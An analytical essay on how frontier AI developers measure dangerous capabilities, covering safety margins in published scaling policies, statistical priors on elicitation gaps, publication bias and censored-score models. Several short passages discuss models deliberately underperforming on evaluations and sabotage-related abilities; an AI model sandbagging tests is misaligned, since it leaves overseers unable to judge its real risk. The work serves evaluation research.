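Anthropic made forecasts like the one for Claude 3 Opus a formal step. Staff would estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks in the next round. Anthropic hoped eventually to rely on these forecasts when judging risk, which is close to the use its employee had warned against.

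The new rule could allow a release without a full reassessment. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with Claude Opus 4, so the policy required no new evaluations, though the company still ran some automated tests.

Outsiders have beaten initial scores in much less than six months. Project Naptime and the best public scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet each did so in about two months.

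In February 2026 Anthropic also gave up the fixed triggers. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Anthropic also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its models are safe, but doesn't commit to meeting that standard itself if competitors don't.

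Versions 3.1 to 3.4, issued between April and July 2026, changed the threshold for automated research and the rules for outside review, among other things, but none restored a numerical buffer. Each report covers older models that are still available, so Anthropic has a regular occasion to reconsider them. Between reports, it must do a further analysis only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks. If someone wrote a much better scaffold for an existing public model, Anthropic could leave the analysis until the next report.

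### What other developers allow for

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of a one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are or estimate how far a score might understate what a model can do. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model might no longer hold, which could include a better scaffold.

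OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so. This acts as a safety margin of unstated size, because safeguards apply sooner when testers are less certain. How well it works depends on whether the testers recognise how much they might have missed.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI planned to keep up with more frequent releases by running quick, repeatable evaluations and periodically checking them with more thorough ones. If a model deliberately underperformed, OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that overcame this or use a conservative upper estimate of the model's true score.

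Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind want testers to match what a motivated attacker could achieve, but the company has weakened its commitment to revisit its safety conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's safety framework. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety case, the structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats. In version 3.0, it said it may do so if monitoring after release shows a need. The company also removed a list of what that monitoring should draw on, which included continued testing. Its internal practice may differ from its public wording, but outsiders now have fewer commitments to hold it to.

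The same assessment scores 12 companies on how well they explain the effect of later enhancements on their capability assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft commits to retesting its models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test, but that score was based on a rule it has since replaced.

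None of these documents derives a margin from measured elicitation gaps. Anthropic chose a sixfold buffer to exceed its fourfold testing interval, based the ten-try rule on an expectation, and counted months for lack of a better measure. METR experimented with GPT-4 in March 2024 to try to find out how large a margin should be, but Anthropic abandoned its numerical buffer seven months later. The companies can also be unsure how well they have tested a model. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) states that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of Claude Opus 4's sabotage-related abilities.

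### Fixed margins and repeated tests

A fixed margin protects against techniques the developer doesn't know about and so can't use to retest its model, such as scaffolds that attackers have no reason to publish. It also applies from the first day, and announcing it in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient result. Stating the margin as a number, such as sixfold, lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it, which they couldn't do if the company promised only "appropriate" margins.

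It is hard to choose how large the safety margin should be. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can solve half of a set of tasks. The table shows the score at which the company would have to act, depending on how much improvement after release it wants to guard against.

| Gain to guard against | Log-odds | Score that triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Best public scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with Anthropic's launch score | 0.54 | 37% |
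| Upper end of the usual gains after a competent first test | 1.0 | 27% |
| Anthropic's ten-try rule, from 10% to 50% | 2.2 | 10% |
| Project Naptime on buffer overflows | 3.8 | 2% |

A company that used the last row for every model would restrict many that could never become dangerous. Pausing also forces staff to change projects and stops other work. If the company used the first row, it would miss a case like Naptime. The margin should depend on how good the first test was, because the same margin can't suit both a carefully tested model and one whose prompt left out the instructions. The measured gains are a better starting point for setting it than a round number.

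Repeated testing avoids some of this guesswork, because each round uses the best methods known at the time. It also lets a company correct its mistakes. The Anthropic employee expected the company to test ahead of schedule if it developed a technique likely to push a model past a warning line. But early testing can only respond to techniques the company invents or hears about.

The weakness of periodic testing is delay. Suppose a company tests every six months and takes another month to reach a decision, as Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed. If useful techniques appear at random times, the company will respond to one after four months on average and seven at worst. Testing more often shortens the wait, but Anthropic's experience in 2023 and 2024 suggests that the tests then become less thorough, and a rushed test with a poor scaffold could miss the gain from a new technique.

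The two methods work best together. For a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, the margin has to cover the gains that might appear before the developer runs the next test and responds to it. A company that tests every three months can therefore justify a smaller margin than one that tests once a year. The 2024 forecast rightly looked at the time until the next test, and it gave Claude 3 Opus only about a 70% chance of staying below the autonomy line for that long. The buffer above the line had to cover the remaining 30% or so.

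### Weights that cannot be recalled

Repeated testing is most useful when the developer can act on the result. Anthropic's 2024 policy lists what the company could do with a model on its own computers: block certain answers, switch to a weaker model in one subject, monitor users more closely, or withdraw the model entirely. Once the weights are public or stolen, none of these measures affects the copies other people have, though a later test can still warn governments and possible victims.

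Safeguards cannot replace a safety margin for a model with published weights, because fine-tuning can remove them. Anthropic notes that this might make it difficult or impossible for such a model to pass the company's tests of resistance to misuse. The argument for releasing the model then has to rest mostly on what it cannot do.

A developer that publishes weights therefore needs a margin for everything that people might add over the years the model remains useful, including scaffolds nobody has written yet and larger token budgets as computing gets cheaper. A margin for three months of likely progress isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that gains from fine-tuning level off is somewhat reassuring, but a developer could rely on it only after an unusually thorough fine-tuning effort of its own.

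Companies that keep their weights private can't rely entirely on retesting either, because the weights could be stolen. Anthropic's 2024 policy accounted for theft in the months after a test, but a thief can keep a copy for much longer. The extra margin a private model needs depends on how likely theft is, and therefore on the company's security as well as its evaluations.

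## Building a prior on the elicitation gap

A prior is a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody has yet measured directly. With a prior on the elicitation gap, a developer could estimate how likely a new model's score is to rise by 0.5, 1 or 3 in log-odds after its first evaluation, and use those probabilities to set a margin.

Medical researchers build priors of this kind from past trials. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a Novartis trial of a drug for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Novartis used eight earlier trials, with more than 500 patients, to predict how many people would improve on a placebo. Results varied between those trials, so the company gave the prior only as much weight as data from 43 patients. That was still enough to run the new trial with 6 patients on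 the placebo and 24 on the drug.

Past elicitation gaps are fewer and much less alike than drug trials, but the same method works.

### Choosing a target and comparable cases

A prior needs a precise target. Suppose a developer wants to predict how much a capable outside team could add to a competently measured first score within six months. The team has a few weeks of work and up to ten times the original token budget, but can't change the weights. The developer would need a separate prior for a thief who could fine-tune the model, and another for the best of a hundred teams, because the best result tends to rise with the number of teams that try.

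The past cases should also be exchangeable, which means that nobody who knew how the tests were run, but not their results, would have reason to expect a larger gain in one than in another. Three results from earlier sections fail this test badly:

| Change in score | Starting point | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | GPT-4 before any post-training | −2.94 | −0.85 | 2.10 |
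| 30% to 38% | GPT-4 after post-training, with a basic scaffold | −0.85 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| 33% to 62.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple scaffold | −0.71 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

The average gain of 1.22 doesn't describe any situation a developer is likely to face. The gain of 2.10 came from OpenAI's own post-training, which a released model has already had. The gain of 1.21 falls to 0.54 when measured from Anthropic's launch score instead of the score Pimpale and colleagues got. Only the gain of 0.36 fits the target without adjustment. A model that first scored 20% could reach 26% with a gain of 0.36, or 46% with the average gain.

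Some gains are only hypothetical. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 software issues, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five. Picking the right scaffold for every issue would therefore add 0.5 in log-odds over the best one, but nobody knows in advance which scaffold that is. Five runs of one scaffold would also have solved more issues than a single run.

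Null results belong in the set too, if someone made a serious attempt to find a gain. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from larger budgets on two of their benchmarks, and leaving those out would make the typical gap look larger. A small gap on a test that few people have tried to beat, such as Cybench in early 2025, is much weaker evidence.

The table lists 16 gains from earlier sections that roughly fit the target. It separates gains that people probably reported because the score had risen, such as those in leaderboard entries and papers introducing a method, from gains in comparisons that the researchers would probably have published whatever the result. Which group a gain belongs in is a judgement.

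| Type of task | Reported because the score rose | Probably reported either way |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.54; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.57; Claude Sonnet 4 0.25 | Qwen on ProgramBench 0.38; larger budgets on TerminalBench 0.06 and SWE-Bench Pro 0.01; Claude Code instead of ReAct 0 |
| Questions and reasoning | GPT-4 Code Interpreter on MATH 0.85; GPT-4 on MedQA 0.75 | Larger budgets on FrontierMath 0.50, Humanity's Last Exam 0.40 and HealthBench 0.01; METR's scaffold for GPT-4 0.36; prompts for o3-mini 0.11 |
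| Hacking | Open-weight model on InterCode-CTF 1.10 | DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench 0.70 |

The zero for Claude Code is approximate, since METR compared time horizons instead of scores, and the 1.10 is a lower bound. The table omits Project Naptime and Palisade's work on GPT-4o because the first tests in both cases handicapped the model. The 16 cases also provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would, because five come from McFadyen and colleagues' study, which used the same six models throughout, and three come from SWE-bench Verified.

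### A distribution that starts at zero

A normal distribution would be a poor choice because it allows negative gaps. A new scaffold can lower a score, but the elicitation gap can't fall below zero because a user can stop using the scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-weight model on filling in missing code. With a limit of ten steps, the model scored 39.6% in the SWE-agent scaffold and 66.6% without it. The scaffold lowered the score by 1.1 in log-odds, but the elicitation gap is zero.

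A log-normal distribution stays above zero and has a long upper tail, but it can't include a gap of exactly zero. The difference between 0.01 and 0.06 is also larger on a log scale than the difference between 0.1 and 0.5, although the first is mostly noise.

The exponential distribution avoids both problems. If the average gap is m, the chance that a gap exceeds x is

P(G > x) = e^(−x/m).

Small gaps are the most likely, and the probability falls steadily as the gap grows. The 16 gains average 0.41, which gives a 9% chance of a gap above 1 but less than a 0.1% chance of one above 3. The second figure is too low, because the true average is uncertain and probably differs between types of task.

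### How sparse data borrow from the rest

Hacking has only two cases, with an average of 0.90. A developer could use that average for hacking, or could ignore the type of task and use 0.41 for everything. A hierarchical model gives an estimate between the two by assuming that each type of task has its own average and that these averages are spread around an overall one. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

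*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends such models for AI evaluations at AISI, partly because they give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points. It warns that models without this structure tend to overstate effects. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, applies related statistical models to the scores of 22 language models and finds that these methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages do.

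A version simple enough to calculate by hand has two levels:

- Within task type k, gaps follow an exponential distribution with average m_k.
- Across task types, 1/m_k follows a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 3μ, where μ is the overall average gap.

The gamma distribution is convenient because the overall average then counts as three extra cases. For a type with n cases whose gains add up to Σg, the estimated average is

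(3μ + Σg) / (3 + n).

For hacking, this is (3 × 0.41 + 1.80) / (3 + 2), or 0.61. The two hacking cases average 0.90, which raises the estimate above 0.41, but the other 14 cases keep it below 0.90. Software has seven cases, so its estimate moves only from 0.26 to 0.30.

The prior for a new model must also allow for uncertainty about m_k. Averaging the exponential distribution over all plausible values of m_k gives

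P(G > x) = [S / (S + x)]^(n + 4), where S = 3μ + Σg.

This has a longer upper tail than an exponential distribution with the same average.

| Type of task | Cases | Average of its own cases | Average after pooling | Median gap | 90th percentile | Chance of a gap above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 4% |
| Questions and reasoning | 7 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 10% |
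| Hacking | 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1.42 | 18% |

A model that first scored 20% on hacking tasks would probably end up below 30%, since the median gap would raise its score to 27%. But there is a 10% chance that a capable team could raise it to 51% or more.

The hacking estimate depends on how strongly we choose to pool the task types. It would be 0.74 if the overall average counted as one extra case, and 0.49 if it counted as ten. A full hierarchical model would estimate the strength of pooling from the data, but three task types are too few to show much about how types differ. Weber and colleagues warn that with fewer than five trials, the assumption about how much trials vary becomes crucial. Anyone who uses a prior like this should therefore report how the estimate changes with the assumed variation between task types.

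### Adding effort, tokens and time

The type of task is only one reason that gaps differ. A fuller model lets the average gap depend on how the tests were run:

ln m = α + u_k + β₁E + β₂ log₁₀B + β₃T

Here α sets the overall level, and u_k is the adjustment for task type k, which follows a normal distribution around zero. E is 1 if the first test handicapped the model and 0 if the test was competent. B is the later token budget divided by the original one, and T is the number of months between the two scores. Using the logarithm keeps the average gap above zero and makes each factor multiply it.

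The handicapped tests, set aside earlier, can now be used to estimate β₁. Palisade's gain of 3.4 and Naptime's of 3.8 are about six times the pooled hacking average of 0.61, which suggests a β₁ of about ln 6, or 1.8. This is probably too high because it relies on two cases chosen for their large gains, but even half that value would multiply the expected gap by about 2.5.

The effect of tokens should vary by type of task, as it did between FrontierMath and HealthBench. The effect of time is the hardest to estimate because most comparisons are between results from the same study, with no delay between them. Where there was a delay, the later team usually also put in more effort. The estimate of β₃ would therefore depend mostly on what the developer assumed beforehand.

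With so few cases, these adjustments will be rough, and a new model may fall outside all past experience. Weber and colleagues' remedy is to mix the prior with a much vaguer one:

final prior = (1 − w) × prior from past cases + w × vague prior

The weight w is the probability that the past cases aren't relevant. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its hacking test has a hidden flaw as serious as Meta's, so it sets w to 0.1. If its vague prior is an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, the chance of a gap above 3 rises from 1.6% to 5%. The chance of an extreme gap therefore depends more on the developer's confidence in its test than on the details of the 16 cases.

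A much larger dataset provides a rough check on the size of these averages. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 agent runs with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks, and separated the effect of the scaffold from those of the model, the benchmark and the individual task. The four components that change with the scaffold have standard deviations of 0.79, 0.69, 0.36 and 0.55 in log-odds. Their variances sum to 1.53, which implies that two scaffolds picked at random would differ by about 1.4 log-odds on average.

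That figure applies to individual tasks. The log-odds of a whole benchmark score move only about half as much, or 0.7, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that a better scaffold hardly changes the outcome. As expected, this is somewhat above the pooled averages of 0.30 to 0.61, because the dataset often pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark. This is a loose check, since most benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the 95% interval for the largest of the four standard deviations runs from 0.06 to 1.74.

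### Correcting for published successes

Of the 16 gains listed, the six that people reported because a score had risen average 0.68, and the other ten average 0.25. Some of this difference is real, since people trying to set a record work harder than people making a comparison, but some is probably because failed attempts go unpublished.

Other fields show how strong this filter can be. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, used replications of experiments in economics and psychology to estimate that statistically significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as others. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology where 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome.

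Machine learning has the same problem in at least one area. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Many of the papers also compared their method with a weak alternative, much as an elicitation study can measure improvement from a badly run first test.

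A filter like this can double the apparent gap. Suppose the true average gain is 0.3, and researchers publish every gain above 0.5 but only one in ten of the smaller ones. The published gains would then average 0.61. Pooling can't correct this bias, because it only shares information among the published results. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about their own model.

Andrews and Kasy's correction uses p(x), the probability that a result of size x gets published. If f(x | θ) is the chance of observing x when the true effect is θ, then the chance of seeing x in a published study is

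p(x) f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ].

The denominator is the average probability of publication when the true effect is θ. Fitting this formula instead of f alone removes the bias, but it requires an estimate of p(x). Andrews and Kasy estimate it from systematic replications or from large collections of studies with known margins of error, but elicitation research has neither.

A cruder method is to give the suspect cases less weight. Statisticians do this with a power prior, which raises the likelihood of the older data to a power between 0 and 1. A case with a power of one third then counts as a third of a case. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best power for a model with one unknown number:

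a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

N is the number of past cases, and D measures how far their distribution is from the one that applies now. For two exponential distributions, D = r − 1 − ln r, where r is the average of the past cases divided by the true average. If the six suspect gains are 50% too large (r = 1.5), the best power is 0.47. If they are double their true size (r = 2), it is 0.21.

Under the formula, any number of published successes is worth at most 1/(2D) unbiased cases, or about 1.6 if the reported gains are twice as large as the true ones. Reznik derived the result for large samples, so it is only a guide here. But missing the best value by a factor of two reduces accuracy only slightly.

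Giving the six suspect gains a weight of one third, and the others full weight, lowers the overall average from 0.41 to 0.32 and changes the priors as follows:

| Type of task | Average gap, before and after | 90th percentile, before and after | Chance of a gap above 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.30, 0.23 | 0.71, 0.55 | 4%, 2% |
| Questions and reasoning | 0.42, 0.33 | 0.98, 0.78 | 10%, 6% |
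| Hacking | 0.61, 0.47 | 1.42, 1.10 | 18%, 12% |

For the hacking model that scored 20%, the 90th percentile falls from 51% to 43%. Dropping the suspect gains altogether would lower it to 37%. If the developer's threshold is 50%, its decision could depend on how much it trusts a handful of papers.

Which cases get less weight matters, because giving all 16 a weight of one third would leave the overall average at 0.41 and only make the prior less certain. Down-weighting successes can go too far, since the record also omits any large gains that attackers have kept secret. A developer deciding whether a model is safe should therefore look at both versions and rely on the lower one only with good reason.

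### Problems with the scores themselves

Log-odds exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. On a 50-task test, going from 25 tasks solved to 26 raises the log-odds by 0.08, but going from one to two raises them by 0.71. When a model goes from none to five, the gain depends on how the tester adjusts the zero. It is 2.5 if the tester adds half a success and half a failure to each score, and 1.9 if the tester adds one of each.

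The best solution is to fit the model to the individual successes and failures, as Hardy and colleagues do, because a score based on one success then automatically gets little weight. Where only percentages are available, a developer can estimate the variance of each log-odds value as 1/successes + 1/failures. For one success in 50, the standard error is about 1, which is larger than most of the gains in the list.

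Testers also tend to choose tasks with room for improvement, as METR did in its GPT-4 experiment. This makes sense for comparing agents, but the results will overstate the gap on a test where the model solves almost everything or almost nothing. Results for a whole benchmark are safer to use than results for the subset where a method worked.

A team may also improve its score on particular questions more than it improves the underlying ability. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A prior for dangerous abilities should predict accuracy on the wider set, since an attacker's target won't be in the benchmark. Gains from teams that tuned on the reported tasks, as Palisade did on InterCode-CTF, therefore deserve less weight, even if nobody filtered the results before publication.

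Memorised answers can bias the gap in either direction. If a developer updates a model between two tests, the new training data may contain the answers, which would make the gap look too large. Keeping only cases with unchanged weights prevents this, although an agent with web access might still look the answers up. If the model had memorised the answers before its first test, its first score will be too high and leave little to gain. The measured gap will then understate the gap on tasks the model has never seen.

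### Whether old gaps predict new ones

Several of the 16 cases involve models from 2023 and 2024, and it isn't clear whether gaps have grown or shrunk overall since then. Some have shrunk. Simple scaffolds came closer to the developer's own score with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reasoning models don't need a prompt telling them to think step by step.

But recent experiments don't support a general rule that better models gain less. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models from three companies with three scaffolds on the GAIA assistant tasks. The researchers predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. A scaffold with several cooperating agents beat ReAct on those tasks for the Anthropic models, but not for those from Google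 and OpenAI. The benefit was more closely related to which company made the model than to how capable the model was. Because the researchers registered their prediction before running the test, this is stronger evidence than most of the gains in the list.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* also found that a small change to the instructions still helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It raised average scores in all four setups on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks are more familiar to models, its effects were small and mixed. Newer models often gain more than older ones from larger token budgets, which is the opposite of the trend for better scaffolds on software tasks.

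A developer can represent this uncertainty by adding a term δY to the equation for ln m, where Y is the number of years between the old model's release and the new one's. The evidence conflicts, so δ should be centred on zero. If its standard deviation is 0.3, a three-year-old case could easily understate or overstate today's average by a factor of 2.5 (e^0.9), while a case from last year would usually be within a factor of 1.35. This gives old cases less weight without requiring a cut-off date.

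The developer can also test the prior as new results arrive. If it records a 90th percentile for each new model's gain, about one in ten models should later exceed that value. None of the 16 gains exceeds the 90th percentile for its type, but this is a weak test because the same gains were used to build the prior. A fair test requires forecasts made before anyone knows the models' later gains, and equal effort to improve each model.

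## Treating scores as censored lower bounds

A developer with a prior on the elicitation gap still has to combine it with the score a new model gets. The usual advice is to treat that score as a lower bound, but this leaves out how much higher the model could score, which is what the developer most needs to know. "At least 30%" is true of a model that could reach 31% and of one that could reach 99%, and the second may be dangerous to release even if the first is not.

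### Runs that stop too early

Suppose doctors follow ten patients for a year to learn how long recovery from an operation takes. Seven recover during the year, and three are still ill when the study ends. The doctors know only that those three will take more than 12 months to recover. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Leaving out these slowest cases would make recovery look faster than it is. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (Parsaee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) warns of this bias and notes that censored cases often make up more than half of a dataset.

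A run that hits its token budget is censored in the same way, except that time is measured in tokens rather than months and the event is success rather than recovery. Parsaee and colleagues mention this use, noting that the event can be an algorithm finishing its work and that extra computing then gives a longer follow-up.

Let T be the number of tokens a run needs to succeed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given set of assumptions, and each run contributes one factor to it:

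- A run that succeeds after t tokens contributes f(t), the probability density of T at t.
- A run stopped at c tokens contributes S(c), the probability that T is larger than c.

In a hypothetical example, five runs each have a budget of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4, 1.5 and 6 million tokens, and two are still unfinished at 10 million. If the chance of success per million tokens is a constant h, each successful run contributes a factor f(t) = he^(−ht) to the likelihood, and each unfinished run contributes S(c) = e^(−hc). The five factors multiply to h³e^(−27.9h), because the runs used 27.9 million tokens in total. This product is largest at h = 3/27.9, or about 0.11. At that rate, 88% of runs would succeed within 20 million tokens. Leaving out the two unfinished runs would give h = 3/7.9, or about 0.38, and a predicted success rate of 98% at 10 million tokens, but only 60% of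 the runs succeeded.

The constant rate also implies that every run eventually succeeds, but some models can't do the task. If a share q of runs would never succeed, a stopped run contributes q + (1 − q)S(c) to the likelihood. The five runs fit best with q at 38%, which lowers the prediction for 20 million tokens from 88% to 62%. The likelihood is only 1.7 times as high as with q at zero, so five runs are too few to tell which prediction is right.

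### From single runs to a whole score

The run-level calculation predicts how the same model would perform with more tokens and the same prompt and scaffold, but not how much a better scaffold would add. To account for better scaffolds, people make the broader claim that the whole score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the standard argument that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of the model. A model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

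In symbols, let s be the log-odds of the measured score and a the log-odds of the score the model could reach at a stated level of effort. The claim that a is at least s, with nothing added, gives this likelihood:

L(a) = 1 if a ≥ s, and 0 otherwise.

Every ability above the score fits the result equally well.

This approach uses the censored part of a model that the economist James Tobin published in 1958, in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables*, to explain household spending on expensive goods. Spending can't fall below zero, so a household that nearly bought a car and one that would never buy a car both record zero. In Tobin's model, now called Tobit, a household that spends something contributes a probability density to the likelihood, and a household at zero contributes the probability of falling at or below zero. An evaluation score is a lower bound, so it contributes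 the probability that the true value is at or above the score.

Tobin knew before seeing any data that spending stops at zero, whereas a model's score of 30% is a limit that depends partly on the model's ability. A much more capable model would probably have scored higher. Pure censoring discards this information because it treats the score as a cut-off unrelated to ability.

Economists have a better tool for this problem in stochastic frontier analysis, which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models* (1977). They were studying firms. The frontier is the most a firm could produce from its labour and machinery, and actual output differs from it because of inefficiency, which can only lower output, and luck, which can go either way. For an evaluation, the same idea gives

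s = a − u + v.

Here u is the shortfall from imperfect elicitation, which is never negative, and v is the luck of the particular test. A common choice for u is the half-normal distribution, which is a bell curve centred on zero with its negative half folded over. Ignoring v for now, the likelihood is

L(a) = (2/σ) φ((a − s)/σ) if a ≥ s, and 0 otherwise,

where φ is the standard bell curve and σ sets how large shortfalls tend to be. Abilities just above the score now fit the result best, and abilities far above it fit badly.

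Economists can estimate σ from the results of many firms, because inefficiency only lowers results and so skews their distribution. An evaluator with one score for one model can't tell whether the model is weak or was badly tested, so they have to estimate σ from the gains measured on earlier models.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks, and its developer considers it dangerous if it could reach 60%. In log-odds, the score is −0.85 and the threshold is 0.41. The developer's prior on the model's ability, also in log-odds, is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, which is centred on 50% and puts two thirds of the probability between 18% and 82%.

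With pure censoring, the developer deletes the part of the prior below the score and rescales the rest:

1. The prior chance that ability exceeds 0.41 is 39.3%.
2. The prior chance that ability exceeds −0.85 is 71.4%.
3. The chance of exceeding the threshold, given the score, is 39.3/71.4, or 55%.

With a half-normal shortfall of scale 0.8, the developer multiplies the prior by the likelihood:

1. The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. Each is weighted by 1 divided by its variance, which gives 0.44 for the prior and 1.56 for the score.
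2. The new centre is (0.44 × 0 + 1.56 × −0.85)/2.01, or −0.66, and the new standard deviation is 1/√2.01, or 0.71.
3. The ability can't be below the score, so the developer cuts the curve off at −0.85. That leaves 60.5% of its area.
4. The area above 0.41 is 6.6%, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is 6.6/60.5, or 11%.

Before the test, the chance that the model was dangerous was 39%. If the score is treated purely as a lower bound, a score of half the threshold raises that chance to 55%. No score could have lowered it, because ruling out capability levels below the score makes the remaining levels more probable.

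| Measured score | Chance of exceeding 60%, pure censoring | Chance of exceeding 60%, half-normal shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | 55% | 11% |
| 50% | 79% | 57% |

A developer who treated scores as purely censored could skip the test, because no result could justify a release that the prior didn't already justify. People who call a score a lower bound usually also believe that the AI model's capability is unlikely to be far above it, and using the one-sided model requires them to state how unlikely.

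The answer depends heavily on σ:

| Scale of the shortfall (σ) | Average shortfall | Chance of exceeding 60% after a score of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 33% |
| 3.0 | 2.39 | 48% |
| No limit | No limit | 55% |

The scale of 0.8 suits a competent test of hacking ability, for which the pooled average gain was 0.61. A scale of 3 would suit a test that might have handicapped the model as badly as Meta's did. Pure censoring is the extreme case, where the shortfall could be any size, so it is appropriate only for a developer who knows nothing about how well the test was run.

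The shape of the distribution matters less here. An exponential shortfall with an average of 0.61 also gives 11%. But after a score of 5%, the exponential gives 1%, more than 100 times the half-normal's figure, because it makes large shortfalls much more likely. A developer who relies on a very low score should therefore check the result with a longer-tailed distribution.

Luck also makes a small difference. If the 30% came from 50 tasks, its standard error is about 0.31 in log-odds. Including this as v raises the chance from 11% to 13%, because the score may have been low by chance.

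Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that a test can't prove a model incapable, but they go too far in saying that a failure provides little evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what is known about how far test scores fall short of models' actual capabilities. Their case is stronger for models that might act against their developers' wishes, because a model that deliberately underperforms controls the size of the gap, and gains measured on models that weren't doing so can't be used to estimate it.

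### When the cut-off depends on the task

Standard methods for censored data are reliable only if the cut-off is unrelated to the outcome. The recovery study would give misleading results if doctors sent some patients home early because those patients looked unlikely to recover. The records would show only that they had been ill for, say, three months, and the analysis would assume that they later recovered as quickly as everyone else.

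*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) states the condition for AI agents: given everything known about a task before the run, the stopping point must be independent of how long the run would have needed. Using the same token budget for every task meets this condition because the evaluator fixes the budget in advance. But the runs it cuts off are mostly on hard tasks, so the finished runs are a poor guide to the unfinished ones.

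Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 1 per million tokens, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the model solves 86% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. An analyst who pools the tasks and assumes one constant rate will estimate that rate at 0.35 and predict that 20 million tokens would solve 99.9% of tasks. The true figure is 82%, because the model solves the hard tasks much more slowly than the pooled rate implies. Fitting easy and hard tasks separately removes the error, provided that the analyst can tell them apart using information available before the run.

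Treating a stopped run as censored assumes that it was as likely to succeed later as runs that were still making progress. Some stopping rules violate this assumption. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, ended repetitive runs, which looked stuck. An analyst should count those runs as failures of that setup.

AISI measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need for it. It describes its method as a penalised logistic fit to "token-censored success rates", which appears to mean that it counts a success only if it came within the token budget, and fits a separate curve of success against task length for each budget. One recent model had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and 4 hours at 50 million.

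This approach avoids guessing what would have happened after the cut-off, because the longer horizon comes from actual runs with 50 million tokens. For the same reason, it doesn't show how the model would perform with 500 million. AISI lists forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open problem.

Checking a random sample of such forecasts can make them more reliable. PROBE, a method Maor Lotan and colleagues published in November 2026, predicts before each task a number of steps within which the agent should succeed, aiming to be right 90% of the time. Checking every prediction would cost too much, so PROBE runs the agent up to the predicted limit with a known probability and otherwise skips the task. If it checks a quarter of the tasks, it counts each prediction it finds to be too low as four, to account for the tasks it skipped.

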